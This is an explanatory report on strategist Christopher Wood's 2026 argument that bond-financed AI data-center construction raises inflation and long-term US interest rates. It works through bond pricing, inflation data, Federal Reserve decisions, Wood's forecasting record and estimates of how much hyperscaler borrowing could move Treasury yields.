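# Christopher Wood's warning that bond-funded AI spending adds to inflation

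## Bonds, interest rates and inflation in the summer of 2026

Christopher Wood is the global head of equity strategy at Jefferies, an American investment bank. In early September 2026 he argued that building data centers for artificial intelligence was adding to inflation, and that the technology companies paying for them with bonds were competing with the US government for investors' money. He preferred gold and the shares of gold miners to long-term US government bonds. His argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that AI building raises prices by using up chips, electricity, equipment and labor (the resource channel). The second is that AI borrowing raises interest rates (the funding channel).

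### How a bond works

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower promises to pay whoever holds the bond fixed interest and to return the original sum on a set date. Treasuries are bonds issued by the US government. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury (2026) offered $58 billion of 3-year notes, $42 billion of 10-year notes and $25 billion of 30-year bonds maturing in August 2056. About $96 billion of the total replaced debt that was coming due, and the remaining $29 billion or so was new borrowing.

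Since the payments never change, the price has to do the adjusting. Take a 10-year bond that pays $40 a year and repays $1,000 at the end. A buyer who pays $1,000 for it earns 4%. Now suppose that new 10-year bonds come to market paying $50 a year. Nobody will give $1,000 for the old bond any more, and its price drops until a buyer would earn 5% on it too. That price is the sum of the remaining payments, each discounted at 5% for every year of waiting:

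$40/1.05 + $40/1.05² + … + $40/1.05⁹ + $1,040/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $923

A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns at the current price. Here the yield rose from 4% to 5% and the price fell by about 8%. Had the yield dropped to 3% instead, the price would have risen to about $1,085. Most daily changes in yield are far smaller than this, so traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

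The prices of longer bonds move more when yields change. A 30-year bond with the same $40 payments would fall to about $846 if its yield rose from 4% to 5%, a loss of 15%, because its holder would receive the low payments for three times as long. Duration measures this sensitivity. A bond with a duration of 8 loses roughly 8% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point.

### What a yield contains

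An investor can lend for ten years by buying a 10-year bond or by making forty three-month loans in a row. A 10-year yield therefore includes the average short-term rate that investors expect over those ten years. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, largely controls the rate on very short loans. The rest of the 10-year yield is the term premium, the extra yield that investors want for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. If they expect short rates to average 3.75% and the 10-year yield is 4.5%, the term premium is 0.75 points. Economists can only estimate it, since nobody observes expectations directly. The funding channel may work partly through the term premium, because a large supply of new long-term bonds could raise it even if investors' expectations of the Fed stayed the same.

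The same yield can be split into expected inflation and a real yield, which is what the lender earns after inflation. The real yield is measured from Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and the Federal Reserve publishes it alongside ordinary Treasury yields. Late in the summer the 30-year real yield was near 3%, close to its highest in 18 years, according to Reuters figures in Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months than in all of 2025*. The ordinary 30-year yield was a little under 5.3%, which leaves somewhat more than 2 percentage points for expected inflation, including compensation for the risk that the forecast is wrong.

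This second split matters for Wood's argument because fear of inflation should show up mostly in the inflation part, while competition for capital should show up in the real yield. According to the minutes of the Fed's July meeting, as quoted by Crane Data (2026), a publisher of news on money-market funds, the latest rise in Treasury yields was 25 to 30 basis points, "driven by corresponding increases in real interest rates." So rising inflation fears probably did not cause that move. Borrowing may not have caused it either, because real yields also rise when investors expect faster growth or expect the central bank to hold its rate further above inflation.

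Companies pay more to borrow than the government does because they are more likely to default and their bonds are harder to sell quickly. The gap between a company's yield and that of a Treasury of similar maturity is the credit spread. Sebastian Mallaby gave two examples on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*. A Meta bond with a duration of about four years paid about 41 basis points more than the equivalent Treasury, while a Meta bond that matures in 2066 paid 140 to 180 more than the 30-year Treasury. Meta issued both bonds, so the difference is what investors charge for lending for longer. Zach Ablon, who runs a credit sales desk at Goldman Sachs, explained their caution on a podcast from Goldman Sachs (2026). He said that thirty years ago Amazon was selling books online, and few people will bet confidently on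 what a technology company will look like thirty years from now.

### One price and all prices

Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices. The best-known US measure is the consumer price index (CPI). Each month, government staff collect prices for food, rent, fuel, medical care and many other items, then weight them by their share of household spending. In the year to August 2026, the full index rose 3.4%, while gasoline rose 27.4% and energy as a whole rose 16.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Economists' steadier "core" measure, which excludes food and energy, rose 2.4%.

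A jump in one price lifts the yearly inflation rate for twelve months and then drops out of the comparison. It turns into lasting inflation only if other prices follow. Some have, such as airline fares, which rose 23.4% over the same year, probably because jet fuel became more expensive. But households that spend more at the pump without earning more have less to spend elsewhere, which tends to hold other prices down.

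The same test applies to AI construction. A shortage of memory chips or electrical transformers raises their prices relative to others, but it adds to inflation only to the extent that the increase spreads to what households pay. The CPI excludes the price of data center servers because households do not buy them.

The Fed's 2% target refers to a different index, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index* (2026), this index covers both what American residents buy and what others buy for them, such as medical care that an insurer pays for. It also adjusts as consumers change what they buy.

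### Oil, deficits and the Fed

The Iran war began in late February 2026. Iran blocked most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supply, and a US blockade of Iranian ships made the oil shortage worse. By mid-August about 13 ships a day were crossing the strait, down from more than 100, according to ABC News' *Government borrowing costs hit highest level since 2007* (2026). Oil cost more than $91 a barrel, almost 30% more than when the war began. The price of a gallon of gasoline had risen from $2.98 to $4.06.

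PCE inflation climbed from 3.5% in March to 4.1% in May, then eased to 3.7% in June. It was again 3.7% in July, the latest month available when Wood wrote, with a core rate of 3.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, July 2026* (2026). A few weeks later the bureau changed how it calculates prices for software, legal services and portfolio management fees, and revised its figures back to 2021. KSL's *Inflation rises less than expected in August; consumer spending surges*, a Reuters story, reported that this lowered both July rates by 0.3 points. The August rates, released the same day, were 3.4% overall and 3% core, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Inflation cooled slightly last month even as consumers stepped up spending* (2026).

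| Price rise over twelve months | All items | Without food and energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPI, July | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| CPI, August | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| PCE, July, first estimate (26 August) | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| PCE, July, revised (30 September) | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| PCE, August (30 September) | 3.4% | 3.0% |

All of these numbers are above 2%, and energy accounts for only part of the excess. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out in *PCE Prices and Spending for July* (2026) that core inflation had never returned to its pre-pandemic range and had lately drifted up. Inflation had been above target for more than five years, but the large technology companies only began borrowing heavily in 2025. Their bonds therefore cannot have started the inflation, though they could have added to it, as Wood warns.

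The federal government was also borrowing heavily. Reuters, in a report relayed by Wealth Professional, put the year's deficit at about $1.9 trillion, or close to 6% of GDP. Ma (2026) noted in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* that private investors had to buy most of that new debt because the Fed was no longer a big buyer of Treasuries, as it had been in earlier periods of heavy borrowing.

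Bond prices fell through the spring and summer. The 10-year Treasury yielded 4.03% on 23 February, just before the war, according to YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026), and 4.73% on 28 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Treasury Yields Snapshot* (2026). In ConvexTrade's daily record, *30Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026), the 30-year yield rose from a low of 4.64% on 27 February and touched 5.32% on 18 August, its highest since 2007. The official daily series, FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), shows 5.31% on 17 August, 5.19% two days later and 5.27% at the end of that week. A new 30-year bond bought when yields were at their February low would have lost about a tenth of its price by mid-August, before counting interest.

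For most of August, it was unclear how the Fed would respond. Leask and Conlon (2026) reported in *30-year Treasury yield tops 5.31%, the highest in 19 years* that its rate-setting committee voted 9–3 on 29 July to leave its rate at 3.50% to 3.75% for the fifth meeting in a row, with all three dissenters wanting an increase. On 18 August, futures prices implied only a 34% chance of a rise in September. Then Kevin Warsh, who had become Fed chairman that summer, told the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole that he would be hard-pressed to call financial conditions restrictive. The 2-year yield, which closely tracks expectations about the Fed, rose from 4.18% on 17 August to 4.34% on 28 August, while the 10-year yield hardly moved. By the morning of the September meeting, investors overwhelmingly expected an increase, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal Open Market Committee press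 conference*.

On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter point, to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first increase in three years, and Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, wrote that it risked a clash with President Trump, who had long demanded lower rates. Warsh explained the decision in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), saying that summer inflation readings had not convinced him that the underlying trend was improving and that too many categories of prices were still rising by more than 3%. Unemployment was low, at about 4.1%, and credit was flowing freely, "particularly for businesses." He also wanted to make sure that price changes in some sectors "do not broaden," which is again the distinction between a rise in one price and a rise in all prices.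 He described business investment as robust but did not mention AI in the statement.

The median committee member expected PCE inflation of 2.3% in 2027 and a policy rate of 4.1% at the end of 2026, which implies one more quarter-point rise. Inflation did not immediately begin to fall toward 2.3%. In October it was 3.8%, and core inflation was 3.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

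### Why cash-rich companies began to borrow

The AI companies had recently begun borrowing in this market on a large scale. The biggest are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For years most of them had little need to borrow. The credit rating agency Moody's, quoted by Ma, described their old model as "asset-light" because they sold software, advertising and cloud services that produced far more cash than they needed to reinvest. For AI, they had to buy buildings, chips and power equipment. By 2026, spending on such long-lasting assets, known as capital expenditure or capex, was using up nearly all the cash from their operations.

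The companies borrowed while they still had money in the bank. Amanda Lynam, the head of credit strategy research at Goldman Sachs, thinks they did so because they expect to keep building for years, and because the revenue from a new investment arrives three months to two years after the spending. Their debts were small and their credit ratings very high, so they could borrow a great deal and still count as safe borrowers.

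Lynam estimates that bonds paid for 27% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2025 and would pay for about a third in 2026, or roughly $250 billion. Those figures imply that capex nearly doubled, from $400 billion to about $750 billion. Most of the extra borrowing came from this growth in capex, and a smaller part from a greater reliance on debt. Cash and other sources still covered about two-thirds of capex.

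Lynam also expects that somewhat higher interest rates would not deter these companies, given the returns they hope to earn. If she is right, they will keep selling bonds at yields that would make other borrowers hesitate. When Wood wrote, he could already point to $223 billion of such bonds in 2026 alone.

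## What Wood argued in September 2026

The $223 billion figure comes from *GREED & fear*, a weekly letter that Wood, who works at Jefferies' Hong Kong office, writes for the bank's clients. A single issue can cover memory chips, Chinese consumer spending and central banks' gold. The letter also reports changes to several portfolios he runs. Wood refers to himself by the letter's name, so "GREED & fear's base case" means Wood's own base case.

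The September argument reached the public through Indian news outlets. The fullest account is 5paisa's *AI Boom Fuels Borrowing Surge* (2026), which the stockbroker published on its website on 4 September. The Free Press Journal (2026), an Indian newspaper, covered the same letter. The two agree on every figure they share. Both paraphrase Wood, so neither gives his exact wording, and either may have dropped his hedges. His October quarterly report supports their reading of the main point. Long Yue (龙玥, 2026), in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes him as writing there that the hyperscalers' demand for long-term funds competes with the federal government's.

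### The argument and its evidence

In the table below, each of Wood's claims stands beside the evidence that the two September accounts report for it.

| Claim | Evidence | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers are borrowing far more than before | $223 billion of bonds so far in 2026, against $108 billion in all of 2025; $29 billion from Alphabet in August alone | Funding |
| They compete with the government for long-term money | Wider credit spreads for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | Funding |
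| AI building takes large amounts of real resources | AI capex supplied about 48% of real GDP growth over the four quarters to mid-2026 | Resource |
| AI is therefore inflationary for now | No price figures | Resource |
| The Treasury does more than the Fed to hold long-term yields down, and AI borrowing makes that harder | No figures | Funding |
| Gold and gold miners are better investments than long-term Treasuries | The claims above | Both |

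The borrowing figures are the firmest part of Wood's argument. Borrowing of $223 billion over about eight months comes to some $28 billion a month, roughly triple the 2025 pace of $9 billion a month, although the total depends on which companies and kinds of debt one counts.

Wider credit spreads are weaker evidence that this borrowing raised the government's interest costs. Wood said in October that spreads had widened by 13 to 16 basis points since early June, Long Yue reported. On Alphabet's $29 billion, that would add roughly $40 million a year in interest. But if the hyperscalers had drawn money away from Treasuries, both the companies' yields and the government's would have risen, and the spread between them might not have changed.

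The 48% figure is also limited as evidence of inflation, because real GDP measures output after removing price changes. A large contribution to its growth shows that companies were building a lot, but not that this raised prices. Wood used the figure mainly to argue that an economy so reliant on one kind of spending would be exposed if that spending slowed. His inflation argument also requires that suppliers cannot keep up with demand.

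He had described such a case in *The Appetite For Memory*, his letter of 22 January (Wood, 2026). According to an online summary, the letter reported that contract prices for memory chips had jumped about 50% in a quarter. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix had already sold all its 2026 output and was reportedly asking large customers such as Nvidia to help pay for production. The shortage was hurting companies that had nothing to do with AI, including makers of car electronics, telecom equipment and consumer gadgets. One of them was Nintendo, whose shares Wood held.

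This is the most concrete evidence he has offered for the resource channel, but it doesn't show consumer inflation. The chips had become more expensive and Nintendo's profit margins were suffering, so the company was absorbing at least part of the cost instead of passing it on to households. Another figure in the same letter points away from inflation. While AI-related investment had grown 15.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, other business investment, excluding housing, had shrunk by 2.8%. AI projects may have been outbidding other companies for equipment and workers, or those companies may have been cutting back for their own reasons and leaving capacity free. Either way, total demand grew more slowly than the AI figures alone would suggest.

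Wood moves between the two channels when he treats the borrowing itself as inflationary. In 5paisa's account, the surge in bond sales adds "another layer" to inflationary pressure. Yet a data center uses the same chips and electricity whether its owner pays with cash or with borrowed money. The bonds put upward pressure on interest rates, and higher rates discourage other people from borrowing and spending, which tends to lower inflation. Bond sales add to inflation only if they let companies build more than they otherwise could. That may well be true here, since Goldman's Lynam expects bonds to pay for about a third of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, but the two accounts do not report Wood making that argument.

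His claim about the Treasury and the Fed concerns the supply of long-term bonds. The Fed sets very short-term interest rates, while the Treasury chooses how much of its debt to sell as long bonds and can buy old ones back. From 9 September, the Treasury was going to raise its purchases of long-dated bonds from $2 billion an operation to at least $4 billion, according to Kitco News' *Gold is having its best month since 1999* (2026). Such purchases push yields down. The Treasury said the purchases were meant to support trading in the bonds and that new debt would replace whatever it bought, so the total debt in private hands should not fall much. But if the new debt is shorter-term, investors have fewer long bonds to absorb.

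In early September, J.P. Morgan (2026) also described an effort to hold yields down, and listed the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing as one of three obstacles to it, along with strong growth and worsening government deficits. It cited a July loan to Japan through a Fed lending facility. Without the loan, Japan might have sold some of its long-term Treasuries to support the yen. This example makes Wood's contrast between the two institutions less clear. The purchases were small compared with the $25 billion of 30-year bonds that the Treasury offered in August, when the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. Yields might have risen further without official help, but Wood's claim needs an estimate of how much further, and neither he nor J.P. Morgan gives one.

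Wood qualified his warning by saying that AI could eventually make the economy more productive and lower costs, and that it could also reduce demand for workers and hold back wages. He noted that labor's share of US output had already fallen to a record low, but he expected most of these effects to come much later. He also saw little sign that AI spending was slowing. His warning therefore covers only the building phase, and he gave no date for its end. The warning is hard to disprove because lower inflation in any later year could mean that the building phase was over.

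### From an "arms race" to "capital destruction"

Wood's earlier warnings about AI mostly concerned wasted investment and share prices. In September 2025 he said an "AI capex arms race" could end in a "massive overinvestment bust," according to Motilal Oswal's *Jefferies analyst warns of AI stock market bubble* (2025). The largest companies were planning about $350 billion of AI spending that year. Later that month he pointed to signs of speculative excess in a rally that had added nearly $15 trillion to the value of the S&P 500 since April, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom fuels market mania as Jefferies flags warning signs* (2025).

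He gave a fuller version at a conference in Kuala Lumpur that November, which Austin (2025) covered for *Fortune* in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*. Wood dated the arms race to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 2023. He said the technology giants had each dominated their own business but were now all spending heavily to compete in the same one, for fear of being displaced. Nearly all the profit so far had gone to the companies selling them chips and data centers. He advised owning those suppliers, the "picks and shovels", and said it was "completely unclear" who would make money from the spending itself. In January he compared AI to the airline industry, which also needs enormous investment and leaves little profit for the companies that invest.

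Through the summer of 2026 he put more weight on debt and on Chinese competition. In June he said the main danger to the rally was a "sudden realisation by investors" that the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic would not earn a return on their investment, according to ANI's *Jefferies Warns AI Malinvestment, Not Chip Supply, Could End Tech Rally* (2026). IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) reported that a month later he warned that companies were increasingly financing the boom with debt instead of their own cash. He also cited data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many AI models, showing that the leading Chinese models processed about five times as much text there as the leading American ones in one week of July.

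The October quarterly drew the most attention because it compared AI to the American housing crisis of 2008. At midyear, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had $2.34 trillion in signed orders that they had not yet delivered. Wood estimated that about half came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was profitable. He argued that the hyperscalers were in effect making unsecured loans to these two customers by building data centers in expectation of payments that might never arrive. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Wood expected a major reset fairly soon and thought that lenders, not stock-market investors, would cause it.

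Wood forecast "massive capital destruction" in the United States, with cheaper Chinese models taking the market. He already held this view before he warned about inflation in September. In July he had used the same phrase and written that this "has always been" his base case, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026).

### Would a bust undercut the inflation warning?

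The two forecasts are compatible because construction raises demand while it lasts and lowers it when it collapses, so a bust in 2027 would not show that Wood had been wrong about prices in 2026. In a bust, orders for chips and transformers would dry up and the hyperscalers would sell fewer bonds, reversing both of Wood's channels. The effect on growth could be large. AI capex contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a press report cited in EconoTimes' *Gold Could Gain if AI Spending Slows, Jefferies Strategist Says* (2026).

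Wood's advice to avoid long-term Treasuries would do badly if inflation fell and the Fed cut rates, because these bonds would be among the investments that gained most. A 30-year bond bought at a yield of 5.27%, the level of late August, would gain about 17% in price if its yield fell by one percentage point. An investor who follows his advice is therefore betting that the inflationary phase will last a while longer, although Wood declines to predict how long.

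Wood argues that gold would do well in a bust too. In late July he wrote that the Fed would be unable to raise rates if the AI boom imploded, and he told investors to start buying gold and gold miners again, according to Kitco News' *Gold can recover despite higher real yields as rate pressures ease* (2026). He added that the "debasement trade," which means buying gold in the belief that governments will let their currencies lose value rather than bring their debts under control, was "only in abeyance." In November, EconoTimes attributed to him the simpler argument that weaker AI spending lowers expected interest rates and so helps gold. Gold pays no interest, so investors give up less income by holding it when rates are low.

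But by the same logic, the boom hurts gold, at least when it raises real yields. Other Jefferies analysts made this point in early August. The real yield on 10-year Treasuries had risen from 1.94% at the start of the year to 2.41%, and gold had fallen about 25% from its peak as investors went from expecting rate cuts to expecting increases. Much of Wood's case for gold therefore depends on a bust, although his case against Treasuries depends on the boom. To prefer gold in both, he needs another reason to expect the dollar to lose value.

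That reason is government debt. In an August letter he noted that federal debt had passed $40 trillion and that the deficit for the first ten months of the fiscal year, $1.799 trillion, already exceeded the previous full year's. He expected the cost of servicing that debt to discourage the Fed from raising rates, which he called "clearly bullish for gold" (Times of Oman, *Jefferies turns bullish on gold*, 2026). Because of the war, he ranked oil and energy shares ahead of gold as a hedge. None of this depends on AI. He had wanted to own gold miners in January for much the same reason, months before the hyperscalers' bonds became part of his argument, so AI borrowing strengthens a preference he already had. The Fed then raised its rate in September despite the government's debts, an early setback for the fiscal argument.

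Wood's readings of credit spreads are also in tension. In September he treated wider spreads as a sign of competition with the government. In October he advised watching spreads for signs that investors were becoming unwilling to finance AI at all. Lenders who fear default usually move into Treasuries, which lowers the government's yield. Wider spreads could therefore mean that AI companies are making federal borrowing more expensive or that they are about to make it cheaper.

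### Wood's forecasting record

Austin credits Wood with spotting the Japanese credit bubble, the dotcom boom and the US housing bubble before many of his contemporaries. The article gives no dates for these calls and no count of his failed warnings, so it is hard to say how unusual his record is. All three calls concerned asset prices and credit, so they make his doubts about AI investment more credible but are weak evidence that he can forecast consumer prices.

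*FT Alphaville*, a *Financial Times* blog, was less impressed. Its writers argued in *This is nuts. When's the crash?* that banks like to employ a few well-known pessimists because they help to sell clients protection against a crash. They described Wood's case as a "sum of all fears" and observed that skepticism about AI had become nearly the consensus by July. The banks' incentive does not show that Wood is wrong, but it is a reason to look at what happened after his recent calls.

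Wood's warnings of a bust came early. In January, analysts expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend $480 billion on capex in 2026. By July the estimate was $695 billion, and by October it was $723 billion, with $993 billion to follow in 2027. Anyone who expected cuts because of his September 2025 warning of an "overinvestment bust" would have been wrong for more than a year. Wood did not claim to know the date, and wrote in July that "the key issue has always been one of timing." This is honest, but it means the forecast cannot be proved wrong until the boom has lasted a very long time.

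He was more specific in January, when his base case was that investors would start questioning the returns on AI spending during 2026. This has largely come true. Technology shares fell in July, and by October chip shares were tumbling even though chipmakers reported record profits, according to CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026). In early November a sell-off erased $2.5 trillion from the value of Nasdaq shares, according to Lee's *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). The spending itself has held up so far, and lenders do not seem about to withdraw. In early December Morgan Stanley forecast about $940 billion of AI financing for 2027, up from about $650 billion in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's 2027 Fixed Income Outlook* (2026).

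Wood's preference for suppliers over hyperscalers worked very well at first. By late January SK Hynix shares had risen 193% in five months, while Microsoft's had fallen 14% since November. In June he increased his holdings of SK Hynix and Samsung during a dip, according to Domain-b's *Chris Wood boosts SK Hynix and Samsung bets* (2026). A month later South Korea's main share index fell nearly 11% in a day, and the two companies were among the biggest losers. One bad day does not cancel the earlier gains, but he had bought more shortly before a slump that his own theory of the boom might have led him to fear.

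According to his January letter, Wood's global portfolio returned 88% between January 2023 and January 2026, compared with 74.1% for a world share index. Part of that lead came from bitcoin, which had gained 335% by the time he sold it. He admitted missing bitcoin's peak the previous October. The result is good, but it is little evidence of how well he judges inflation or bonds.

Wood has been both wrong and right about gold in 2026. In January, with gold at $4,866 an ounce, he kept his mining shares although some experienced investors were anxious to take profits. By early August gold was near $4,000. His advice in late July to start buying again was much better timed. According to Kitco News' *Schroders turns bullish on gold* (2026), gold came close to $4,700 in August and stood at $4,381.50 on 2 September. The press reported his warning about AI bonds two days later.

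## Economic theory: how borrowing to build can raise prices or interest rates

### Demand now, supply later

A company that starts building a data center needs electricians, steel, transformers and chips right away. The computing it will sell comes later, as do any goods or services its customers can produce more cheaply with it. Until then, the project adds to demand without adding to supply. How much this raises prices depends on whether suppliers have spare capacity. A transformer factory running at half speed can fill an extra order at much the same price by adding a shift. If the factory is sold out for two years, one buyer can get a transformer sooner only if another waits, so buyers bid up the price until some of them drop out.

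AI builders have run into shortages of this sort in several markets at once. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, reports in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment have all become bottlenecks. It adds that companies may overbuild as they sign long contracts to secure capacity while they can. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), attributes part of the rise in equipment prices to a mismatch in investment, with AI companies expanding much faster than the chipmakers that supply them.

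AI itself is unlikely to relieve these shortages soon. In an interview for *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, said AI is likely to speed up other tasks before the physical work of building. He doesn't expect the early productivity gains to make data centers easier to build.

A dollar of AI investment can add less than a dollar to total demand in the United States. Some of it goes to foreign suppliers, such as chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan, although American buyers then pay the higher import prices. Other construction can also shrink. McKay notes that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing has weakened while data centers have grown. Electricians can move from building houses to building data centers, but lumber that homebuilders don't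 use does not increase the supply of memory chips. Competition for resources can therefore sharply raise a few prices even when total investment is no higher than usual.

AI can also raise demand through the stock market, even without any construction. The S&P 500 rose 80% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay uses a rule of thumb that households spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth, from which he estimates extra consumption of one-half to 1 percent of GDP. Wood's argument, as the press reported it, leaves out this effect, which doesn't depend on hyperscalers selling bonds. The omission matters because consumer spending affects consumer prices more directly than server orders do.

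### Competition for savings

In the funding channel, extra borrowing can raise yields because borrowers need savers to lend to them. Suppose that at a real yield of 2%, savers offer $1,000 billion a year and borrowers want exactly that much. If hyperscalers then seek another $100 billion, savings fall short at 2% and yields rise. Say that each extra tenth of a percentage point leads savers to offer $5 billion more and other borrowers to take $15 billion less. Yields will then rise by half a point, to 2.5%. At that level savers offer $1,025 billion, other borrowers take $925 billion and the hyperscalers take $100 billion.

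Of that $100 billion, $75 billion came from projects that other borrowers gave up and $25 billion from households that cut their consumption. The country gets more data centers, fewer houses and fewer restaurant meals. Real yields are half a percentage point higher, but total spending is the same as before, so there is no general pressure on prices.

The size of the rise depends on how much other borrowers cut back as yields go up. The federal government does not shrink its deficit in response to higher yields, and Goldman's Lynam expects the hyperscalers to keep borrowing too. If other borrowers in the example cut their planned borrowing by only $5 billion for each tenth of a percentage point increase in yields, yields would have to rise by a full point. Foreign savers could limit the increase by lending more.

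### What connects higher rates to higher prices

Yields in the example moved freely, but in practice the Fed sets the short-term rate, and whether AI borrowing becomes inflationary depends largely on the rate it chooses. Economists compare that rate with the neutral rate, or r-star, the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. In the example, the neutral rate rose from 2% to 2.5%. A central bank that kept its real rate at 2% would have loosened policy, because its rate would now be below neutral. Fewer people would cancel their spending plans, so much of the AI spending would add to existing demand instead of replacing it.

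Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, thought the United States was exposed to this danger. In a May speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026) said that the real policy rate was below most of his colleagues' estimates of its long-run neutral level, while inflation was well above target. He added that low policy rates could raise long-term yields if people stop believing that inflation will return to 2%. Yields would then rise because of inflation rather than the competition for savings that raises them in the funding channel. The Fed's rate increase in September made an inflation-driven rise in yields less likely, though it was only a quarter point.

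A government that holds long-term yields down can have a similar effect, which may be how Wood's remark about the Treasury fits into his inflation argument. If official purchases keep yields below the level that balances saving with borrowing, some homebuilders and companies go ahead with projects they would otherwise drop. The Treasury's purchases were small, however. A central bank's purchases have a stronger effect because it pays with newly created money, but the Fed was no longer a big buyer of Treasuries.

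New bank credit is another possible source of inflation. A pension fund that buys a Meta bond uses money its members have already saved, whereas a bank that makes a loan credits the borrower's account with a new deposit. The loan can therefore add to demand at once, without anyone first having to spend less. But the Fed influences banks' funding costs and can raise its rate to slow their lending, so bank credit causes lasting inflation mainly when the Fed allows it. This effect is also more relevant to bank loans to data center developers than to the hyperscalers' bonds, because insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold many of those bonds.

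### Would paying in cash be less inflationary?

Suppose Alphabet owes its builders $10 billion and owns $10 billion of Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. It can sell the bills to pay the builders, or keep them and sell $10 billion of new 30-year bonds. Other investors have to provide $10 billion either way, because Alphabet's cash pile already helps finance the government, and someone else must take over that lending if Alphabet sells the bills.

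The two methods leave investors holding different securities. The 30-year bonds push up long-term yields more than the bills would, which discourages slightly more borrowing by others. Paying for the same data center with bonds is therefore probably a little less inflationary than paying from cash.

Bonds can add to demand if the company could not have built the data center without them. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect the size of the planned investment to force companies to move from operating cash flow to debt. Lynam's estimate of $250 billion in bonds for 2026 is around 0.8% of US GDP, which is the most direct demand the bonds could have added. The true figure is lower, since the companies could have sold shares or run down their cash, and the construction would have displaced some other spending.

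Borrowing lets companies build more, but it also makes the boom easier to stop and probably makes it end more abruptly. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, points out that companies which paid for everything out of retained earnings were insulated from the credit markets. A company that depends on bond buyers has to slow down if they lose confidence, whatever it thinks of its own prospects.

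### How far might $223 billion move yields?

Nobody has a well-tested estimate of how AI bonds affect Treasury yields, but economists have spent decades estimating the effect of government debt. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates* (Schafer, 2024) explains that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, assumes long-term rates rise by 2 basis points for each percentage-point increase in the ratio of debt to GDP. *How sensitive are interest rates to higher federal debt?* (Plante, Richter and Zubairy) estimates about 3 basis points. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, says other studies find 3 to 5 basis points and criticizes the CBO for using a lower figure.

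These estimates are hard to make because deficits usually grow in recessions, when interest rates fall, so a simple comparison can make debt appear to lower rates. Plante and his co-authors get around this by comparing changes in the CBO's five-year debt projections with changes in the rate that investors charge for a five-year loan starting five years from now. That rate depends less on the current state of the economy.

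To apply their results to AI bonds, assume that US GDP is $32 trillion a year. This fits the federal deficit of about $1.9 trillion being close to 6% of GDP. Borrowing of $223 billion is then 0.7% of GDP, and the CBO's figure implies a rise in yields of

0.7 × 2 ≈ 1.4 basis points.

The second column of results below uses $500 billion, or 1.6% of GDP, to allow for a much larger year of borrowing.

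| Assumed rise per point of debt to GDP | $223 billion | $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 basis points (CBO) | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 basis points (Plante and colleagues) | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 basis points (top of the Mercatus Center range) | 3.5 | 7.8 |

All of these figures are small compared with the rise in the 30-year yield, which was nearly 70 basis points between its February low and its August high. Even the largest figure for $223 billion would account for only about a twentieth of that rise.

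The table counts the bonds as a one-time addition to debt. Investors may instead see them as the start of many years of borrowing, and because bond prices depend on expectations, deficits would then be the better comparison. Plante and colleagues find that a one-point rise in the projected deficit, as a share of GDP, raises the same long-term rate by 17 basis points, because deficits tend to persist and pile up. The hyperscalers' pace of $223 billion in eight months is about $335 billion a year, or 1% of GDP, which would imply a rise of roughly 18 basis points. At $500 billion a year, the rise would be 27. A homebuyer might notice effects of this size, but they require investors to believe that in five years the companies will still be borrowing this much on top of what was previously expected, and Wood expects a bust well before then.

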